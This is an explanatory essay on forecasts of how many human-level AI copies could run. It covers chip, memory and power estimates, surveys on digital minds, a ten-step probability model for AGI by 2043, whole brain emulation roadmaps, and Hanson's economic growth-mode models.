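Shiller estimates that the world's output of AI chips in 2025 equaled about five million Nvidia Blackwell processors, with a combined peak speed of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. He starts from Nvidia's announcement that it had sold more than 3.5 million Blackwells and guesses at the rest of the market. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips doubles every ten months. If that pace has held, the chips made in 2026 have a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

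At peak speed, that is enough for 30 million copies at the brain's speed, or three million at Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s. But chips rarely reach peak speed, and companies already use most of them to train models and serve customers. At a third of peak speed, a million brain-speed copies would need a tenth of the year's output. A large developer could probably manage that if the copies earned more than the chips' previous uses. A million copies at 10^16 FLOP/s would need the entire output, which no single developer could get quickly.

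Memory also limits how many copies can run, and a FLOP count leaves it out. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, and it often sits idle during the read. Cotra's model has 3 × 10^14 parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take about 1,500 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory apiece, even for a single copy.

Those chips can serve many copies at once, because all copies use the same parameters and the chips can read them once for the whole group. At the lower precision that one byte allows, 1,500 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the faster Blackwell version, have a peak speed of about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough for 1,350 copies at 10^16 each. Running one copy costs nearly as much as running a thousand, which favours mass production. However, each copy must also store its own record of its task, so long tasks with a lot to remember will reduce the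 number of copies below what the formula gives.

Electricity affects the hourly cost less than it affects how many copies could run. A B200 draws 1,000 watts and reaches 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the usual precision. At a third of peak speed, a brain-speed copy uses about 670 watts, which costs 13 cents an hour at Shiller's price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million copies would need 670 megawatts plus cooling, which is the output of a fairly large power station.

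Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could support about 10^23 FLOP/s with current chips at peak speed, or 100 million brain-speed copies. He doesn't expect power to be a major limit below 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP/s, because chips become about 40% more energy efficient each year and the electricity would cost less than $100 billion. He concedes that delivering electricity to the right places may be difficult in the near term, and a forecast for the first few years after human-level AI depends on that delivery.

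Later growth could be very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Their estimate combines growth in computation, better algorithms and improvements made after training, such as teaching models to reason or use tools. Much of that growth comes from better models rather than more copies, so it can't be used as a growth rate for the number of copies. Once a system is good enough for a job, the number of copies grows as the supply of chips increases and each copy becomes cheaper to run.

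### Two counts of digital minds

Shiller mainly wants to estimate how many digital minds there will be. To decide which systems count, he looks for five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system doesn't need all five, and he leaves open whether it would be conscious.

His first method starts from demand. For each use, such as virtual friends, tutors, employees or characters in a simulated world, he chooses ranges for when a suitable product will appear, how many people might want it and how quickly they will adopt it. A simulation draws values from these ranges thousands of times or more. For robot pets, for example, he gives a 50% chance that no suitable product ever appears and otherwise expects one between about 2028 and 2032. He assumes that at most 10% to 30% of likely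 customers would eventually buy one.

His second method starts from the supply of computation. He projects the total speed of the world's AI chips, assumes that digital minds use a small fraction of it, and divides that fraction by the speed one mind needs. In the moderate scenario, chip production is ten times higher by 2032 and digital minds get 0.01% of the computation. In the optimistic scenario, production is 25 times higher within ten years and they get 0.1%. Both scenarios use the small Llama-2 model as the benchmark for one mind.

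| Year | Demand, median | Demand, upper estimate | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

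The upper estimate adds the 97.5th percentiles for every use, so it assumes that all of them are extremely popular at once. From 2035 onwards, the median demand estimate and the moderate supply estimate are within a factor of three, but that agreement depends on how much computation one mind is assumed to need. If it needs as much as a human brain, the moderate supply estimate for 2030 falls from 44 million to 62,000.

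Most of the digital minds in the median forecast are companions, tutors and assistants, so these numbers don't measure how many human-level workers could run. A virtual friend that chats for six hours a week counts as much as an AI worker that runs all the time. A billion such friends would average only 36 million conversations at a time. Shiller also isn't sure that AI workers would count as digital minds, since companies may get more from tools without a personality or lasting goals.

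His chip projections are more useful here than his totals. In his moderate scenario, 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s are available in 2030. If the chips ran at peak speed, a million brain-speed workers would need less than 0.2% of that, and a tenth of it could run 62 million. If human-level AI existed by 2030 and needed about as much computation as a brain, the world would almost certainly have enough chips to pass the number test.

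Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how soon afterwards the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity means the capacity to benefit or suffer harm in a way that matters morally.

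| Welfare capacity equal to | Median time after the first digital mind | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. Many of the reasons for fast growth also underlie the copy formula. Developers could switch their training computers to running digital minds, and copying software is cheap. Other respondents expected weak demand, regulation, energy shortages or moral objections to slow growth.

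According to one comment, a trillion digital minds would need 10^27 FLOP/s, based on the brain's speed, and this much effective compute might exist when the first digital mind arrives. Of Shiller's five scenarios for physical chips, only the most optimistic reaches 10^27 FLOP/s by 2050. A billion minds would need 10^24 FLOP/s, which the moderate scenario reaches in the early 2030s. The survey's figure of a billion minds is therefore much easier to defend than its figure of a trillion, unless better software greatly reduces the compute each mind needs.

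A population of excellent AI software engineers with no subjective experience would add nothing to the survey's count, while one system with an enormous capacity for suffering might count as thousands of people. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Their results show that informed people expect rapid copying, but give little evidence about when a million AI workers will cost less than human wages.

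### Ten steps and a very low probability

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are far more sceptical. They wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges gave AGI a 10% to 45% chance by 2043. The target was AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they take to mean that the systems are already deployed at scale. Neither dismisses AI, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They list ten things that must happen, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities.

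The last column below shows how the answer changes for an easier target, a million systems that do only cognitive work. Its values are illustrative.

| Step, by 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | A million cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 90% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 90% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 79% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Not needed |
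| Chip and power supply expands massively | 46% | 95% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
| Wars don't stop it | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 90% |
| Depressions don't stop it | 95% | 95% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 23% |

The usual objection is that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Even if every step had a 79% chance, the product would be only about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this and reply that their steps are general enough to cover different technical routes, and that their estimates already account for how the world would change if the earlier steps succeeded. They assume, for example, that the world would build chip factories much faster than it does now if AGI were in sight.

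This is a fair defence of the method, but the calculation is very sensitive to how much computation AGI needs, which is uncertain and affects two steps. The less it needs, the cheaper it is to run and the fewer chips the world needs, so the two steps tend to succeed or fail together. If running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, the chip step should therefore be much easier. At $25 an hour, a million systems working 2,000 hours a year would cost $50 billion, about half of what Shiller thinks the world spent on leading AI hardware in 2025. The 46% is easier to understand for their own target of replacing most of the world's workers, which could take a thousand times as many systems.

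The running-cost step makes the largest difference. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and give an 80% chance that AGI will need within four orders of magnitude of that. They also think current hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and will improve by no more than two within fifteen years. AGI would then be affordable only if it needed at least a thousand times less computation than the brain. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 17%, close to their estimate of 16%.

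Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, with the same hardware and the same spread, raises the probability to 79% and the final answer from 0.4% to 2%. Experience since 2023 supports Carlsmith's lower estimate for at least some work. Models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, using a tiny fraction of the computation that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain. The abilities AI still lacks may need far more computation.

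The 40% for the step about learning is also too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that many human skills take years of practice, with feedback that comes one step at a time. But only one model has to do that practice, so slow learning would delay the first competent system in each field without limiting the number of copies. It would still be a serious problem for jobs that change quickly or differ between employers, because each copy would have to learn those on the spot.

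A forecaster who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates would give each of the two software steps a probability of at least 90%, while someone who expects long training horizons would stay closer to the original 24% for both together. Most of the disagreement about 2043 now comes from this difference. Leaving out robots raises the probability for 2043 by a factor of only 1.7.

The probabilities for the five remaining steps, which cover regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions, multiply to 38%. These risks deserve more attention than most forecasts give them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of AI chips, and many compute models ignore this possibility. But a disaster prevents success by 2043 only if it causes a delay longer than the time left. If everything else is ready in 2032, the deadline can be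 met even after a ten-year interruption. The 38% is therefore probably too low for anyone who expects the technology early, and about right for someone who expects it around 2040.

### Robots and factories

The copy formula leaves out the equipment that physical work requires. A million cognitive workers could write software, handle legal cases and design machines, but they couldn't lay bricks. The surveys' definition of HLMI covers every task, so a forecaster using it also has to account for robots, which factories must build one by one.

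Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots will exist in large numbers by 2043 if the earlier steps succeed. They think that despite decades of effort, robots are still much worse than human bodies at basic tasks, but that AGI would speed up robot development. Shiller expects robots to remain niche for most of the next ten years and to make up a small share of digital minds after that, because their bodies stay expensive even when the computation is almost free.

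Some physical work doesn't have to wait for robots. A cognitive system could tell a less skilled person how to repair a sink, or control machines that already exist. This would raise output, but employers would still have to pay the worker. Research also depends partly on physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI labour to accelerate mathematics and computer science the most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, much less.

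Chip factories also limit how many copies can run. New ones take years to build, so when human-level AI first arrives, the copies will run mostly on chips from plants that already exist or are under construction. Better software can still raise the number of copies quickly during that time. Adoption by employers may take longer than building factories or improving software, since Davidson expects firms to take about ten years to hand over most cognitive work.

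## Forecasting the emulation of human brains

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) considers emulation, in which a computer runs a model of a scanned human brain, whereas the forecasts by Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all concern AI that developers train. An emulation, or "em", can learn a job as the original person would. Hanson imagines training one em and then making a million copies.

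Brain emulation doesn't require a giant training run, so the forecast doesn't need to estimate training compute. But this also means a project that has just emulated a brain won't have leftover training computers to run many copies immediately, and it may own only enough computers to run one.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out what emulating a brain would require, drawing on a workshop they held in Oxford with neuroscientists and computing experts. In their account, a team needs a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but doesn't need to understand how the brain produces thought. If the inventory and rules are right, intelligent behaviour should follow. They thought this gave emulation a clearer goal than AI research, which had no good way to measure how close it was to success.

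### Scanning, cell models and computers

Technicians using methods like today's would scan a brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging every slice with electron microscopes. The workshop's consensus was that each point in the image should measure about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. A compressed map of a whole human brain at roughly that resolution would fill about a billion terabytes. If the only problem is that scanning takes too long, a project can solve it by buying more microscopes.

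Software must then turn the images into a working model by tracing each fibre from slice to slice, finding the synapses, identifying the type of every cell and estimating how each one responds to signals. Electron microscopes show a cell's shape well but reveal little about its chemistry, and nobody knows how much of a cell's behaviour researchers can infer from its shape. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls this problem "functionalization" and treats it as largely independent of scanning. Extra money helps less here, because the obstacle is what neuroscientists don't yet know.

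Finally, a computer has to store the model and update it fast enough. The emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but these add little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating convincing sights, sounds and touch would take several hundred trillion operations per second, far less than emulating the brain itself.

Emulation becomes possible when the last of these three requirements is met. If fast enough computers arrive last, people will see emulated mice and monkeys years before an emulated human. If the cell models arrive last, fast computers and good scanners will already exist, so researchers could go from emulating simple animals to emulating humans with little warning.

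### What each level of detail requires

The computation needed to emulate a brain depends on how finely the model has to represent it. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels and give processing estimates for eight of them. The dates are the earliest years in which they expected a $1 million computer to run one human brain in real time. The slower trend follows the price of ordinary computers, which they expected to deliver ten times as much computation per dollar every 6.4 years. The faster trend follows supercomputers, for which they expected a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years.

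| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and when they fire | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
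| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Most workshop participants thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Those levels need between a thousand and ten billion times as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is for doing what the brain does by any method, whereas an em has to copy the brain's method. The level 4 figure of 10^18 FLOP/s may be too low, because Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second, which multiply to 10^19.

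A $1 billion project could start 19 years earlier on the slower trend or 11 years earlier on the faster one. For level 5, that means starting in 2049 or 2022. The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

Prices since 2008 have fallen at a rate between the two trends. Shiller's estimates imply that $1 million bought AI chips with a peak speed of about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2025. The faster trend reached that speed in about 2016, and the slower one reaches it in about 2036. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year after 2025, a $1 billion project could run one level 5 emulation in about 2038, and a $1 million machine could run one in about 2058. The real dates would be later, because chips rarely reach peak speed and simulated neurons may need more precise arithmetic than AI models do.

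The twenty years between those dates matter for mass production. A $1 million machine that runs nonstop for five years costs about $23 an hour before electricity, which many jobs could support, while a $1 billion machine costs about $23,000 an hour. If computers are the last requirement to be met, the first em could appear two decades before ems can compete with human wages. But if computers are ready by the time the cell models arrive in 2060, ems would be affordable immediately. Running a million of them would still require more than $500 billion of machines.

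### Sandberg's probabilities

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced single dates with ranges. In each run, his program picks values at random for the uncertain inputs:

1. It chooses a level of detail, usually within a level or so of detailed electrical modelling, and a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
2. It projects computing power along a curve that eventually flattens, and finds when the budget buys enough.
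3. It picks a year within the next three decades for the start of serious work on scanning, which then takes about ten years.
4. It picks a date for the neuroscience from a much wider range, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate it.
5. It takes the latest of the three dates.

Across 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064, with a 25% chance by 2053 and a 75% chance by 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. These probabilities assume that emulation eventually arrives. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became powerful enough, so the chance of having emulation by 2064 is closer to 40% than 50%. It is lower still for anyone who doubts that emulation can work at all.

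Computers were the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of successful runs and the median date moved to 2059, but computers never became good enough in 51% of all runs. The choice of price data therefore affected the chance of success more than the median date.

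Sandberg also estimated how many ems could be run for $1 million when emulation first worked. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, the number was at most one and could be as low as a thousandth. If scanning or neuroscience was last, the number was often many, and in extreme cases billions, though Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those extremes. He fairly described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, but it is the most explicit forecast of emulation available.

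### Worm, fly and mouse

The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its complete wiring in 1986. Bradley and Saad report that researchers have only recently begun to simulate its whole brain, after years of failed attempts, and that two 2024 studies imperfectly reproduce a limited range of its behaviour. The wiring diagram was evidently not enough, and Sandberg and Bostrom had noted in 2008 that detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons were missing, probably because the cells are so small.

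Mapping brains has gone better than simulating them. In 2020 Google researchers and their collaborators reconstructed the central part of a fruit fly's brain, with about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synaptic connections. The FlyWire project mapped an entire adult fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Google researchers are also trying to map the mouse hippocampus, which has roughly a million neurons, or about 1% of the mouse brain. A mouse brain has only about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain.

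The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons to 140,000 in 38 years. A crude extrapolation of that average growth rate reaches the 10^11 neurons of a human brain in about 2107, or 2137 if the rate is calculated up to the partial fly map of 2020 instead. Each estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two maps. AI that traces neurons automatically could speed up the work a great deal, but neither date includes the time needed to turn a map into a working model.

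Large simulations exist too, though they aren't emulations. In 2021 researchers used a supercomputer to simulate 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion connections in a human-sized model of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The model reproduced only resting activity and ran 600 times slower than a real cerebellum, so simulating an hour of activity would take 25 days.

### Hanson's survey of researchers

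Hanson expects emulation within roughly a century. In his blog post *Researcher returns diminish*, he says this date isn't central to his argument, which depends on emulations arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. He thinks they will because, at past rates of progress, other AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield.

That estimate comes from an informal survey by Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that his old field of probability-based AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. Over the next five years, he asked researchers in other fields the same question. He asked them to judge their fields as people had conceived them twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can define a field around whatever has gone well.

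If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, and continues at the same rate, then:

Years remaining = T ÷ f − T

| Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
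| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |

The same calculation in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% in 2012 leads to exactly that date.

The calculation assumes that progress continues at its average past rate. Of the nine people who told Hanson whether their field was speeding up, four said it was, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing. Acceleration would greatly shorten the estimate. A field that covers 5% of the distance in its first twenty years needs 380 more years at the same pace, but less than 70 if its pace then doubles every twenty years. Hanson thinks a sudden change of pace is unlikely. According to AI Impacts, he thinks AI progress probably won't be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

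It also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. That would make sense if each subfield advanced separately, but large neural networks have since improved language, vision and reasoning together. Hanson's list of subfields also did not include deep learning.

A larger survey in 2016 gave much earlier dates. AI Impacts used 107 answers from machine-learning researchers and got a median of 36 years from 2020. Experience explains part of the difference, since Hanson asked people who had spent at least twenty years in their fields. Answers from the eight respondents in the 2016 survey with that much experience implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. Older researchers may have a better sense of how hard the problems are, but it seems at least as likely that their averages include many slow years before progress picked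 up, since two thirds of the respondents reported acceleration. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* raises another possibility, that Hanson's conversational method led people to give answers close to his own.

We can check one of the answers against later progress. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Kautz told Hanson that language processing had come 10% of the way in twenty years, though faster in the last five. At a constant rate, it would have come only 15% of the way by 2026, which is very hard to believe given current language models.

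### Could other AI arrive first?

Language models have changed Hanson's forecast less than most people's. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives a median of about 2150 for human-level AI and says he is pretty sure it won't arrive in the next thirty years. He recalls that impressive AI demonstrations drew him to Silicon Valley as a young man, and says similar ones have appeared every decade since 1950. He would rather track the share of the world's payments that goes to AI's contributions, which he says has long been very low and has risen very slowly.

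However, he has become less confident in this order, and now considers emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He also says that people are bad at judging how far the field is from human-level AI, because minds are far more complex than they feel from the inside. I think this counts against his own survey as much as against the optimists, since he had asked researchers to make that kind of judgment.

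One objection to Hanson's original order is that brain research could lead to other AI before anyone completes an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that researchers might work out how small circuits in the cortex function, or what rules the brain uses to learn, and build those into an ordinary AI system. In his closest reply, Hanson compares a brain to a tangle of someone else's compiled code. Programmers learn little from inspecting such code, so he doubts that studying and altering ems would even double the pace of other AI research.

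He gives a similar answer to people who expect ems to invent better AI almost at once, for example because a million brilliant em researchers could run at a million times human speed. Those ems would cost as much as a trillion ones running at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously first. The rate of progress also seems to rise only with about the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about ten times faster.

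These replies are reasonable for a world that already has ems, but they don't address partial discoveries made decades earlier. A single learning rule could be much easier to extract than the design of a whole brain. The more immediate problem for Hanson's predicted order is that ordinary AI has advanced rapidly without detailed brain maps.

The required level of detail is a separate problem. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is feasible only if there is some scale below which the details of the brain stop mattering, as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. Even within the workshop's preferred range, needing level 6 detail rather than level 4 delays the $1 million date by 25 to 45 years. Hanson's argument still holds with a delay of that size if other AI is centuries away, and he says ems would come first even if they took many centuries. His argument allows much less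 delay if other AI could arrive by 2150, and none if the forecasts for the 2030s are right.

AI could also make emulation arrive sooner. Bradley and Saad note that AI systems already clean up brain images, fill in missing data and automate much of the work of reconstructing connections, and that large numbers of AIs doing research could speed up the rest. But in that case, trained AI would probably be doing most research before the first em ran. Sandberg and Bostrom expected some of the scientific and economic reasons for building ems to disappear if that happened.

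## Using economic growth to date the transition

The forecasts so far all start from technology, such as the computation a mind needs, the tasks AI can complete or the detail in a brain scan. Economic history provides a check that uses none of these. Cotra defines TAI by a tenfold jump in the world economy's growth rate. Growth has jumped before, so a forecaster can use past jumps to estimate how often they happen and when the next might come.

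Hanson built two economic models, only one of which predicts a date. That model fits a curve to past world output and extrapolates the date and speed of the next jump, without assuming anything about its cause. The other assumes that machines have become cheap enough to do most jobs, and derives the effects on growth, wages and the number of machines.

### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to the end of the twentieth century. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economist Brad De Long estimated it from population, since most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson added newer estimates for the earliest dates and found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the whole series well.

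| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson measures the speed-up for hunting relative to the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, for 16 doublings in all.

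The figure for hunting can be checked with population estimates from Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He says the number of early humans grew from about 10,000 to about four million over two million years. That is a factor of 400, or 8.6 doublings, so each doubling took about 230,000 years.

The figure for industry needs more explanation, because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson joins an old mode to a new one with this formula:

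Output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are what the old and new modes would each produce alone, and a sets how sharply the new one takes over. His estimate of a is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it quickly. For industry it is only 0.094, because industry and farming helped each other. The change to industry is so gradual that it was still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years and, according to the fit, growth would keep speeding up.

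A simpler model that sums four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that model, industry has already reached its full growth rate, doubling every 15 years.

### The date and speed of a fourth mode

Hanson estimates the next mode's speed by assuming that the next speed-up will be about as large as an earlier one. Dividing 6.3 years by the three factors in the table gives doubling times of 16, 15 and 9 days. He calls this "remarkably precise", but the precision comes from the model he prefers. The four-exponential version includes two milder speed-ups and gives doubling times from less than three weeks to four years.

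To date the transition, he assumes that the industrial growth mode will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The estimated date depends on which growth he counts.

| Method | Dates from earlier modes of output | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Three modes, counting all growth in output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Three modes, counting only the dominant mode's own growth | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

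Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson calculated them, and their median is about 2066. He concluded that the change would probably come within a century. In the final version, from December 2000, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this.

Estimates such as 2072 rely heavily on growth continuing to speed up. The industrial economy had doubled 9.2 times by 2000 and would need 6.8 more doublings to match the 16 of brain growth. To get there by 2072, it would have to double every 10.6 years. But David Roodman, who studied the same history for Open Philanthropy, puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, only twice what it was in 2000. If later doublings also take 19 years, the sixteenth will come in about 2129.

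Hanson's 2008 article uses rounder figures of nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. By that count, the next growth mode is either overdue or due around 2075. The article also projects that growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that output doubles every week to every month. Those doubling times are too short for the figures given, because dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

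Either speed would leave very little time to react. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 it has increased output by a larger factor than all of history and prehistory up to 2040 did.

### How much can three modes show?

Three modes of economic growth give only two transitions, and the estimated size of the first depends on rough guesses about ancient populations. Hanson accepts that the pattern may not continue, but thinks anyone forecasting growth would be foolish to ignore it.

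Hanson also tested the method using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it estimated that industry would become dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time barely changed. Hanson concluded that this kind of model predicts growth rates better than dates. This limits its use for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive.

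Other curves fit the same history. Many of them have no separate modes, and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger until output becomes infinite on a particular date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to population and put the date in their title, Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives a date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. The date also depends on which centuries are fitted. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth between 500 and 1000 AD gives a date of about 2100, while growth from 1300 to 1950 gives one in the late twentieth century.

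Researchers don't agree on what counts as a change of mode either. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) finds breaks in productivity growth around 1650, 1830 and 1930, all within what Hanson treats as one transition. According to a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, people who fit these curves, including Hanson, rarely check systematically whether a better fit justifies the extra parameters.

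Hanson himself reached a later date by another route. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, considers how much of their income people are willing to invest. For a typical investor, his equations give:

g = (x × p − n) ÷ (1 − x)

- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- x is the share of income saved, divided by the share of an investment's return that goes to the investor.
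- p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year.
- n is population growth, which was 1.4% a year in the 1990s.

Hanson estimates that x rose from 13% in 1750 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. With x at 68%, growth is 2% a year. It would be 5% with x at 80%, 13% at 90% and 29% at 95%. If x keeps rising by 0.2 percentage points a year, growth reaches 5% in about 2055 and 29% in about 2130, and x approaches 100% around 2150. Hanson inferred x from past growth rates rather than measuring it directly, and he calls the growth rate for 1750 very crude.

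The same economist has used much the same history to produce dates from the 1960s to the 2160s. That history makes it hard to claim that growth can never jump again, but it gives no basis for choosing between a forecast of 2035 and one of 2100.

### When machines can do most jobs

The second model doesn't depend on ancient data. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, usually dated 2001, starts with a standard equation for what an economy produces:

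Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

- Y is output and A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour, which includes human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them.
- K is other capital, such as factories, roads and education.
- M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them.
- α, β and γ are the percentages by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02.

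While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Cheaper computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Computer prices keep falling, and once a machine worker costs no more than a human one, investors build as many as they can profitably use. Employers then won't pay a person more than a machine costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

Hanson's 2008 article compares human jobs to land and machines to a rising sea. Machines take over the flooded jobs but raise the value of the jobs still above water. For example, mass-produced cars took away saddle makers' income but made car designers more valuable. Wages fall once the water covers a wide plateau, which represents the many jobs that people and machines do about equally well.

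The growth rate before and after the switch comes from one equation:

g = (a + w × h + c × d) ÷ (1 − β − c)

- a is the growth of general technology, 1% a year.
- h is the growth of the human population, 1.5% a year.
- d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson has the price halve every two years, which is 34.7% a year, compounded continuously.
- w and c are the weights of human labour and of computers. Before the switch they are 0.25 and 0.02. Afterwards computers take over labour's weight, so w is 0 and c is 0.27.

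| | Before the switch | After it | After it, if some jobs stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of human labour | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Weight of computers | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year | 31% a year |
| Output doubles every | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Human wages | Rise by 2.8% a year | Halve every two years | Rise by about 30% a year |

The number of machine workers grows even faster than output. Once machines do nearly all the work, their number grows at the sum of the 45% rate at which output grows and the 34.7% rate at which wages fall, so it doubles about every ten months. A million of them would become almost three billion in ten years. Output per worker, counting machines as workers, halves every two years, as wages do. A job that pays $50 an hour at the switch would pay about $1.60 ten years later. People could still become much richer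 if they own a constant share of the machines and other capital, but those who live on wages alone could not.

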